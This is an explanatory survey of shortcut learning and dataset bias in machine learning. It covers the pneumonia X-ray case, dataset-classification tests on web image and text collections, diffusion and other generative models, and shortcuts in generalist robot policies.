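# Shortcut Learning and Dataset Bias in Deep Generative Models

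## What shortcuts and dataset bias are

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to pick up rules that give right answers on the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned little about pneumonia itself. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

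In the original study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Because of this gap, ranking scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a random scan with pneumonia ranks above a random scan without it; guessing gives 0.5.) Their network, trained on scans from both hospitals, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

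The usual account slightly simplifies the evidence. Zech and colleagues found the token's influence in a separate network trained only to identify the hospital. That network did not need the token, because most regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The pneumonia model also used information from the lungs. It still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when tested within each hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. Even those scores may partly reflect a subtler shortcut, since another network distinguished Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

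Zech and colleagues found more convincing evidence in an experiment where they set the pneumonia rates themselves. Each training cohort drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that same rate, the model scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The only change was how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. Indiana contributed just 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the drop there is uncertain, but the model did clearly worse in Indiana than on the two hospitals only when their pneumonia rates differed.

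### Features, biases and shifts

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the right answer in every domain of interest. For pneumonia, the core features are the marks the disease leaves on the lung. A spurious feature, such as the metal token, correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a learned rule that works on the training distribution (the cases from which the training examples are drawn, and how often each occurs) but fails when a coincidental pattern in that distribution no longer holds.

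Which features are core depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear against water, so a model can do well by using the background. The background is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, but core if the task is to recognise the habitat, in which case the bird's plumage is spurious. The survey formally defines a spurious correlation as any correlation, even a perfect one, between the answer and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it.

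A spurious correlation can come from the world itself or from the way someone collected the data. Waterbirds live near water, so even a perfect sample of the world would show them mostly against watery backgrounds. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population it should represent, so the signature is a clear case of it. The watery background is a case only if the model has to work where birds and backgrounds mix more freely. Geirhos and colleagues use the term more loosely and also count natural pairings, such as cows on grass, as dataset biases. The narrower sense is useful because people must name the target domain, meaning the population on which they will use the model, before they can call a dataset biased.

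A difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. There are three standard kinds:

- In covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and answer stays the same. The average NIH patient in the X-ray study was 47 and the average Mount Sinai patient 63. If the same shadow means the same thing at both ages, a model that moves from one hospital to the other meets covariate shift.
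- In label shift the answers change in frequency, while cases with a given answer look as they did before. An influenza winter that triples the number of pneumonia patients would do this.
- In concept shift the same input comes to have a different answer. The labelling software for Mount Sinai counted a scan as positive when the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, whereas the other two systems labelled less liberally. Identical scans could therefore carry different labels.

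Data are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Only out-of-distribution tests expose a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network could solve the task by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, which was higher for the stars because they were larger. A simple network learned to use location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved.

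Those training images don't favour one rule over the others. Which rule is learned depends on inductive bias, the learner's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. This bias comes partly from the architecture. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method also contribute.

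### How generative models work

The examples so far are classifiers, which take an input and return a label. A deep generative model is a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the common aim of these models as bringing the model's distribution, p_model, as close as possible to the data distribution, p_data. A standard measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the data of log p_data(x) − log p_model(x). The first term doesn't depend on the model, so reducing the divergence means raising the average log-probability that the model gives to the training examples. This objective treats core and spurious features alike. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, conclude that a model fitted to biased data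 should be expected to replicate the bias.

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a small cloud of possible latent codes, each a short list of numbers. The decoder turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises clouds that differ from a simple bell-shaped distribution. To make a new image, one draws a code from that distribution and decodes it. Where the clouds of different images overlap, the decoder returns something like their average, which is why these models tend to produce blurry pictures.

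An autoregressive model generates its output one piece at a time. It expresses the probability of a whole sequence as a product, p(x₁) · p(x₂ given x₁) · p(x₃ given x₁ and x₂), and so on, and a network computes each factor. Training raises the probability of the piece that came next in the training data. Most large language models work this way, with words or fragments of words as the pieces.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that they could produce high-quality images with a short recipe. Take a training image x₀, pick a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, draw random noise ε, and mix the two:

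xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so noise gradually replaces the image. The network receives the mixture xₜ and the step t, and returns ε̂, its estimate of the noise ε. The loss is the squared error, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖². Generation runs the steps in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step down to step 1, it subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.

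Because the model is trained with squared error, its best guess at the noise is an average. When hardly any of the image is visible, that average covers everything in the training set that could lie underneath, and common combinations of features count for more than rare ones. Ideally, the denoising steps together still reproduce the training frequencies, including those of rare combinations. To get a particular kind of image, the user supplies a label or text prompt as an extra input. Many systems also apply guidance during sampling, which takes the difference between the predictions made with and without that input and pushes the output further toward the prediction made with it.

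### What it means for a generator to generalise

A classifier generalises when it labels unseen inputs correctly. A generator has no single correct output, so the term has several meanings for generators. In the weakest sense, used in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), a model generalises when its samples are new but consistent with the training data. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model cannot both memorise and generalise in this sense. A diffusion model that has fully memorised its training set produces only copies, whereas a classifier can memorise its training set and still label new inputs well.

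A model could draw ten thousand different new cows and still reproduce a bias in its training data by putting them all on grass. A more demanding test is whether it can produce combinations of features that were rare or absent in training. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) applied this test to variational autoencoders and to generative adversarial networks, an older type that trains a generator against a second network that learns to detect fakes. One of their datasets showed coloured discs that varied in size, position and share of red, with about 2,000 possible combinations. Models trained on only 10 to 20 combinations reproduced those almost exactly and made hardly any others, while models trained on about 100 produced many new ones. This depended on the variety of combinations in training, and neither larger networks nor twice as many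 images changed it. Zhao and colleagues add that new combinations are not always desirable, since some objects come only in certain colours.

In the other demanding sense, a model generalises if it follows a rule in new conditions. For example, a video model that has seen only slow-rolling balls would also have to generate a fast ball's motion correctly. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour, such as objects generally falling downward, but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

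### Two digits and two colours

A small example illustrates these terms. It is a simplified version of several test datasets made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Roos and colleagues use a version with coloured backgrounds. *Learning from Failure* (2020) uses one with coloured digits, in which between 95% and 99.5% of the images have the colour assigned to their digit.

A dataset might contain 1,000 images of the digit 0 and 1,000 of the digit 1. The background is red for 950 zeros and 50 ones, and green for the other 50 zeros and 950 ones. Shape is the core feature and colour is the spurious one. Images that follow the correlation, such as a zero on red, are bias-aligned, and images that break it are bias-conflicting. The alignment rate, ρ, is the share of images that are bias-aligned, which is 95% here.

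A classifier that uses only colour scores 95% on this training set and about the same on new images from the same source. It scores 50% on images with random colours, and 5% when the colours are reversed so that 95% of zeros are on green. Its accuracy always equals the alignment rate of the data. Average accuracy also hides the fact that the errors are concentrated in particular groups. If the training images are divided into four groups by digit and colour, the classifier gets every image right in two groups and every image wrong in the other two. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore zero even in training. A large network can memorise the 100 exceptions, which hides the problem by raising training accuracy to 100%, but it still depends just as much on colour when classifying new images.

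The type of shift depends on which features the model uses. For a model that uses the whole image, reversing the colours causes only covariate shift, because an image of a zero is still labelled 0. For a classifier that uses only colour, the reversal causes concept shift, because the share of red images labelled 0 falls from 95% to 5%.

When asked for a zero, a generator that has fitted the same 2,000 images well paints a red background 95% of the time. This matches the data but is wrong for a user who wants colour to vary freely, and whose target domain therefore has an alignment rate of 50%. If the background were red 99% of the time, the model would show bias amplification, which is a higher alignment rate in its output than in its training data. Measuring this rate requires some way of classifying the generated images. A model that can still draw a zero on green when explicitly asked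 has the wrong frequencies, but one that cannot has the more serious defect of failing to separate digit from colour.

The same numbers can illustrate the main repairs. An importance weight is the ratio of a case's frequency in the target domain to its frequency in the training data, and it multiplies that case's contribution to the loss. If the target is half bias-aligned and half bias-conflicting, each bias-aligned image gets a weight of 50/95, or about 0.53, and each bias-conflicting image a weight of 50/5, or 10. Augmentation changes the training examples, for instance by repainting the backgrounds at random, so that colour no longer predicts the digit. Recalibration leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs, for example by keeping one in every 19 red zeros and all the green ones, so that the two colours are equally common.

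### Four views of where the fault lies

The generator did what it was trained to do, and researchers disagree about the cause of the result. One view is that the data are at fault, because they tie colour to digit and include too few counterexamples. A second is that networks learn some cues more readily than others and may rely on colour even where shape predicts the digit better. A third is that the training objective is at fault. Geirhos and colleagues observe that a classifier can use any feature that separates the classes, without modelling what realistic examples look like. A model that must produce the whole image also has to account for the digit's shape. This is the argument for generative classifiers, which choose the label under which a generative model assigns the input the highest probability. The fourth view is that the network has often already learned the core features, but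 its final step, which turns features into answers or sets how often each output appears, was fitted to the wrong population. The X-ray model could still rank scans within a single hospital, which is at least compatible with this view.

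## The view that the data are at fault

The simplest explanation of a shortcut is that the model learned what the data contained. Torralba and Efros (2011) make the classic argument in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. If every car in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. The solution is to add examples that connect the two. They admit that the algorithms may also be part of the problem, since people learn to see in narrow surroundings too and can still recognise things elsewhere.

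The argument is strongest when the task is to reproduce the data. In the example of the coloured digits, the classifier that relies on colour misclassifies exceptions that were in its training data, so the data are only partly to blame. The generator matches its data, and different data would change its output. jbetker (2023) came to a similar view after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* reports that training runs with different settings gave strikingly similar results, and that the models approximated their datasets "to an incredible degree", including frequencies that don't matter.

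### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros also devised a test of how distinctive datasets are, now known as dataset classification. The test involves training a classifier to identify which of several datasets an image came from, and then trying it on new images. If the datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could do no better than chance.

Their simple classifier, trained on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, correctly identified which dataset an image came from 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some of this accuracy reflects the datasets' different aims, since some concentrate on whole scenes and others on single objects. But when they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier still picked the right one of five datasets 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One dataset favoured side views of cars, and another favoured racing cars.

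Because of these differences, car classifiers scored 53.4 on average on images from the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on images from the others. The score is average precision, which reaches 100 when every car ranks above every other image. For training a car detector to use on the PASCAL VOC benchmark, an example from the LabelMe dataset was about a quarter as useful as one of PASCAL's own. Torralba and Efros suspected that the images without the object were part of the problem. Boats nearly always appear on water, so unless a dataset has many pictures of empty rivers and lakes, a classifier can learn to detect the water instead of the boat.

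Researchers hoped that much larger collections from the web would be less biased. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on three of them: YFCC, 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, 12 million captioned images from across the web; and DataComp, a billion captioned images from the web archive Common Crawl. They trained a network on a million images from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

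Liu and He then checked that the network had not memorised its training images. They split YFCC at random into three pseudo-datasets, which differ only by chance. With few images, a network could memorise which set each one belonged to. Training failed at 100,000 images per set, or at 10,000 if random crops and other alterations made the images harder to memorise. Accuracy on new images stayed at about 33% even when training succeeded.

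The real collections gave the opposite result. More training images raised accuracy on new ones. Altering the training images also helped, raising accuracy from 43.2% to 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection. The features the network learned were even somewhat useful for recognising objects. A simple classifier built on them scored 27.7% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, compared with 6.7% for one built on an untrained network. These controls rule out memorisation but do not identify the patterns the network learned.

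### What gives the dataset away

To find the patterns, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, reduced the images to one kind of information at a time, trained a new model on each version, and measured how accurately it identified the collection an image came from. On the original images, they got 82.0% accuracy with a shorter training run than Liu and He's.

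| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, which carries most of the texture | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects, from a segmentation model | 73.2% |
| Depth of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Outlines, from a simple edge detector | 71.0% |
| Coarse structure only, without fine detail | 70.4% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| A sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
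| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

A network can identify which dataset an image came from using almost any part of the image, and texture gives accuracy closest to that of the original image. Cutting the images into patches 16 pixels wide and shuffling them hardly lowered accuracy, so the network relied little on the overall layout. The datasets also differ in content, in ways that fit where their images came from. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many products and graphics on plain backgrounds.

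Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the test mostly detects image size. The collections hold images of different sizes, and resizing them all for the network leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. To show this, they tested networks trained on the three collections with 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures. When the textures measured 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, a typical size for CC, the networks assigned between 49% and 57% to CC. Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank every real image to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarged it again, which weakens the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

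Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried the comparison without training on dataset labels. An existing vision model, DINOv2, turned each image into a list of numbers that mainly reflects its content, and an algorithm sorted the images into three clusters. Even with the most favourable matching of clusters to collections, only 47% of the images fell in the cluster matched to their own collection. They conclude that the usual test greatly overstates how much the collections differ in content.

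The textures are convincing evidence that the networks use image size. The dataset classifier has therefore learned a shortcut itself, since researchers meant it to compare contents. The clustering is weaker evidence that the contents barely differ. Clusters follow the largest differences between images, such as people versus products, and two collections can contain very different proportions of each without forming separate clusters. The written descriptions in the earlier study contain no pixels, yet the collection can be identified from them about twice as often as by guessing. The figure of 84.7% therefore probably exaggerates the differences in content, but those differences are real. Saleknia and Sabokrou also found them. The images that their clusters matched correctly were mostly people and indoor scenes in CC, commercial images in DataComp and outdoor views in YFCC.

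### Signatures that survive training

A dataset's signature matters for generators only if they reproduce it. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of the three collections and generated images from each model without a prompt. A classifier told the three sets of generated images apart 77.6% of the time, close to the 82.0% for real images. However, this classifier learned from generated images, so it may have used quirks of the individual generators.

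Mansour and Heckel (2024) avoided that problem in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, which applies the test to the text collections used to train language models. They trained their classifiers only on the original texts. Three of the collections, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, come from the same web archive and were filtered in similar ways, yet a classifier identified the source of a passage 74.8% of the time. A second classifier, trained on three collections that differ more from one another, was right 89.76% of the time. They then ran this second classifier on passages written by three language models, each trained on one of those three collections. It matched 89.15% of the passages to the right collection, so the models had reproduced almost everything it used to tell the original texts apart.

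Mansour and Heckel also tested mixing the data as a remedy. They trained one small language model on each of seven collections and another on an equal mixture of all seven, with the same total amount of text. Each single-collection model was the best at predicting text from its own collection. The mixture model came second on all seven and first on two outside benchmarks. Liu and He found a similar pattern with images. A network trained on a mixture of six collections had the best average result across them, although the total number of images was the same.

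### How merging narrow datasets creates shortcuts

Unlike robot data, web collections are broad and overlap heavily, which makes them easy to mix. A generalist robot policy is a network that takes camera images, and usually a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Many such policies train on Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million recorded episodes from separately collected sub-datasets.

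In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge sub-dataset. In simulation, all three consistently picked up a coke can instead, a task found only in another sub-dataset, RT-1. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the policies relying on visual cues in the scene and ignoring the instruction.

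They measured two properties of the pool that could cause such failures. Diversity is how much the scenes within one sub-dataset vary, and disparity is how far apart the sub-datasets are. To calculate them, pre-trained networks turn the first image of each episode into a vector of length 1, with similar scenes getting nearby vectors. The similarity of two vectors a and b is exp(−t‖a − b‖²), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. A larger t means that two scenes must be closer to count as similar. The two measures are then:

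diversity = 1 / (average similarity of two scenes from the same sub-dataset)

disparity = 1 / (average similarity of two scenes from different sub-datasets)

A sub-dataset of identical scenes would have a diversity of 1, the lowest possible value. The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, a recent one designed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. Disparity between the robot sub-datasets was lower than among image collections when t was small, because nearly every scene is a tabletop in a room. It was higher when t was large, because only close matches count then and scenes from different sub-datasets rarely match closely. The pooled scenes therefore form tight, separate clusters. Of the 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset.

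Two propositions connect this structure with shortcuts. Let u be a core feature, such as the position of an object, and v a spurious one, such as the camera's viewpoint. The entropy H of a feature measures its variety in bits, so that n equally likely values give log₂ n bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one feature reveals about the other. Xing and colleagues use a normalised version:

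Ī = 2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

This value is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The propositions assume two sub-datasets of equal size, with u and v independent within each, so any correlation in the merged data comes from the merging.

The first proposition covers sub-datasets that have no viewpoints or positions in common. The viewpoint then reveals which of the two sub-datasets an episode came from and nothing else about the position. That is exactly one bit, so I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of each feature in the merged data is its average entropy within the sub-datasets plus one bit. Hence H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, one for each feature in each sub-dataset. Substituting gives:

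Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and Ī is 1. The viewpoint fully determines the position, so a policy could succeed throughout training without using the object. If each sub-dataset has four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3. The shortcut is then less useful but still there, because the viewpoint gives one bit of information about the position, enough to rule out half of the positions.

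Removing that last bit takes overlap, which is the subject of the second proposition. Let K be the total frequency of the shared values, added up over both features and both sub-datasets. It runs from 0, when the sub-datasets share nothing, to 4, when they share every value. The proposition gives an upper bound:

Ī ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K)

Suppose that half of each sub-dataset's four viewpoints and half of its four positions also occur in the other sub-dataset. Then K = 4 × ½ = 2. The bound falls from 1/3 to 2/10, or 0.2, and the exact value is 0.1.

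The proof works only if shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, and the bound can fail if they are not. For example, with two viewpoints and two positions, one sub-dataset might use the first viewpoint in 95% of its episodes and, independently, the first position in 95%, while the other does the same with the second viewpoint and the second position. They share every value, so K is 4 and the bound is 0. Yet Ī is about 0.55, and guessing the position from the viewpoint would be right 90.5% of the time. A few shared examples are therefore not enough to remove a shortcut, because how often each sub-dataset contains them also matters.

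### Testing the theory on robots

Xing and colleagues ran controlled experiments in LIBERO, a simulated environment for robot arms. The task was always to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl started in different places and the instruction changed accordingly. Each of two sub-datasets paired its own set of starting positions with its own range of camera angles, and the tests swapped these pairings. Xing and colleagues counted successes and also had people score each attempt from 0 (the policy tried to follow the instruction) to 1 (it clearly performed the task that went with the camera angle in training).

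The experiments tested three policies: Diffusion Policy, which has no language input; MiniVLA, a small model that also takes instructions; and π₀, a stronger model already trained on large robot datasets. With narrow, widely separated ranges of camera angles, all three relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded in the swapped tests. As the ranges became wider or closer together, the policies first stopped performing the wrong task and only later began to succeed at the right one. More varied bowl positions helped the two policies with language input but not Diffusion Policy, probably because images alone did not indicate which features mattered. Xing and colleagues chose angles around the point where behaviour changes, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in ordinary robot data.

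Adding variety to the data can also worsen generalisation. In a further experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own. MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests fell to zero because every viewpoint now identified a single task. The original sub-datasets had in effect split into ten smaller ones. The researchers therefore warn that adding more data with the same fragmented structure can harm generalisation.

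In an experiment on a real robot arm, π₀ was trained on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed from the right. With the cameras swapped, it succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, raised success to 75%, with no sign of the shortcut. The new demonstrations did not show either bag from the missing side; they only broke the rule that each viewpoint goes with one task. Artificially generated views from the other side also helped, though less. With ten trials per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but the improvement is large.

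### Whether better data are the only cure

Later work supports the diagnosis. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with them, because the scene almost determined the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), policies carried out the familiar task for a scene even when the instruction was blank or named a different task. Removing the object used in the familiar task made them better at following the new instruction. The instruction can also be the shortcut, as in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), where it triggers a familiar movement instead of one that fits the scene.

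But better data may not be the only solution. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) also blames a lack of variety in the demonstrations, but adds a term to the loss instead. During training, this term keeps changing the visual features that identify the task, which makes them unreliable and encourages the policy to use the instruction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) changes both the data and the training. One network learns from visually altered demonstrations to separate the task from its surroundings, and the policy learns to predict that network's description of what comes next. This method averaged 69.1% success on LIBERO-Plus, a test of robustness to visual changes, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative.

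If a different loss can weaken a shortcut while the demonstrations stay the same, the data cannot be the whole cause. To explain the coke can example, Xing and colleagues note that scenes in the robot pool differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do, and suggest that networks pick up the visual cue first because it varies more. Such a preference is an inductive bias of the network, so this explanation also depends on more than the data.

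## The view that networks learn the easiest cue first

Biased data make a shortcut possible, but a network could often learn a better rule from the same data. In photographs of celebrities, for example, a network could identify blond people with zero error from the hair alone. Networks trained on a standard set of such photographs still rely partly on the person's sex, because only 0.85% of the photographs show blond men. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the data cannot fully explain cases like this.

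Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn into nested levels. The widest level holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel. A smaller set fits the training images, though some of these rules only memorise the images and fail on new ones. An even smaller set also passes an in-distribution test. In the task of telling stars from moons, rules based on location, size or shape all pass. Only the shape rule keeps working when the objects move or change size, so it belongs to the innermost level, the rules that hold out of distribution. Training data and an ordinary test set can rule out memorisation, but they cannot separate the location rule from the shape rule, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

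### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they built artificial examples from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the potential shortcut. The sign of each number agreed with the label at a chosen rate, which set that feature's predictivity. They then multiplied each number by its own amplification factor and wrote both into a list of 100 input values. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

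When both features agreed with the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even when it was the worse predictor. This happened, for example, when the feature was amplified 64 times and agreed with the label 85% of the time, against 90% for the other feature. The ideal classifier weights each feature by how well it predicts the label. Deeper networks deviated further from this ideal, while purely linear ones stayed close to it.

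Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a · μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero. The distance μ rises with predictivity, from 1.04 at 85% to 1.28 at 90%, so the network becomes more sensitive to the weaker of two such predictors once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The derivation relies on several approximations and predicts the direction of the preference better than its strength.

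The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a standard convolutional network relied too much on the larger object even when its colour was the worse predictor. When sorting landbirds from waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive and made the background steadily more predictive. Accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy again.

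### How the training signal flattens

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, helps to explain why it matters which cue a network learns first. With two classes, each example has a margin m, which is positive if the network classifies it correctly and grows with the network's confidence. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to the size of that curve's slope, 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability (m = 0) and 0.0067 when m = 5.

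Puli and colleagues provide a simple case. Their inputs contain a core feature that always matches the label, a shortcut that matches it 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 columns of random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. Training then goes roughly as follows:

1. At the start every example pulls equally hard. The shortcut's weight grows faster because its input is larger, and each unit of that weight also changes the output more. After allowing for the exceptions, the shortcut's contribution to the output grows about 80 times as fast as the core feature's.
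2. The shortcut soon accounts for the 900 or so examples that follow it. By the time their margins reach 5, each pulls about a 75th as hard as it did at first. All of them contain the core feature, but they now do little to strengthen its weight.
3. The 100 or so exceptions still pull hard. They favour the core feature, but they also favour any noise that happens to identify them, and the model can memorise them through that noise.

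The trained model got every training example right. On new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, although a model using only the core feature would have scored 100%. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient training with this loss approaches the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that if the exceptions are few enough, the noise columns numerous enough and the shortcut large enough, the final model depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This can happen even when there are more examples than weights.

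Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, which seems to conflict with this result. But their inputs contained only the two features, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise the exceptions.

Researchers call this loss of signal gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that strengthening the dominant of two coupled features reduces the trained network's response to the other. The paper gives the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks every best move. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, its error is zero, so further training does not teach it chess.

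If the flattening is part of the cause, changing the loss should help even when the data stay the same. *Gradient Starvation* adds a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming ever more confident based on one cue. On the celebrity photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. It also raised accuracy on coloured digits with reversed colours from 23.7% to 68.4%. The digits result is weaker evidence for the view because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. That is enough to explain why a network would prefer colour.

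Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found across several datasets and architectures that larger learning rates made classifiers rely less on spurious features. They link the effect to bias-conflicting examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

### Preferences in generators

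This mechanism does not transfer directly to generators. A generator has to produce the whole image, so it still receives a training signal for shape after it gets the colour right. But generators have inductive biases of their own.

Besides testing new combinations with coloured discs, Zhao and colleagues trained models on images that all contained the same number of objects. After training on images of six dots, a model generated images with anything from four to nine. The training sets held between 100,000 and a million images, so a shortage of data cannot explain the error. When every disc in the training set had the same size or position, the generated discs matched it closely, but they matched a fixed proportion of red less closely. When half the discs were 30% red and half were 40% red, the models most often generated discs that were about 35% red, a proportion that never occurred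 in training. Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs) gave similar results, with both convolutional and fully connected architectures.

These errors show that a generator can depart from its training data even when that data is plentiful, and that it reproduces some features more exactly than others. They are not shortcuts, since no cue stands in for another. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) later corrected the counting error by also giving a GAN images with four, five and seven dots as examples of what not to produce. The GAN then generated images with six dots, so the network could represent the right number, although ordinary training had not made it do so.

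Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on scenes with two objects, in which one pair of shapes appeared in only about a quarter of the possible colour pairs. When the data covered four pairs of shapes and four pairs of colours, the model rarely gave the restricted shapes new colours. With nine of each, it used all the colours for those shapes almost equally often. As with the discs, the result depended on how varied the training data were. This fits both the view that networks learn the easiest cue first and the view that the data are at fault.

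*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025) tested a more extreme pairing. In one version of its data, half the images of each digit were green and half were red. In the other, every 1 was green and all other digits were red. The study trained GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models on each version without labels, then used classifiers to sort 1,000 images from each model. When a GAN was trained on the skewed data, 87% of its 1s and only about 1% of its other digits were green. With the balanced data, 35% of its 1s were green. The study repeated the test with thick, thin, swollen and broken digits. In every case, diffusion models mostly kept the rare feature with its original digit, while variational autoencoders did so less strongly.

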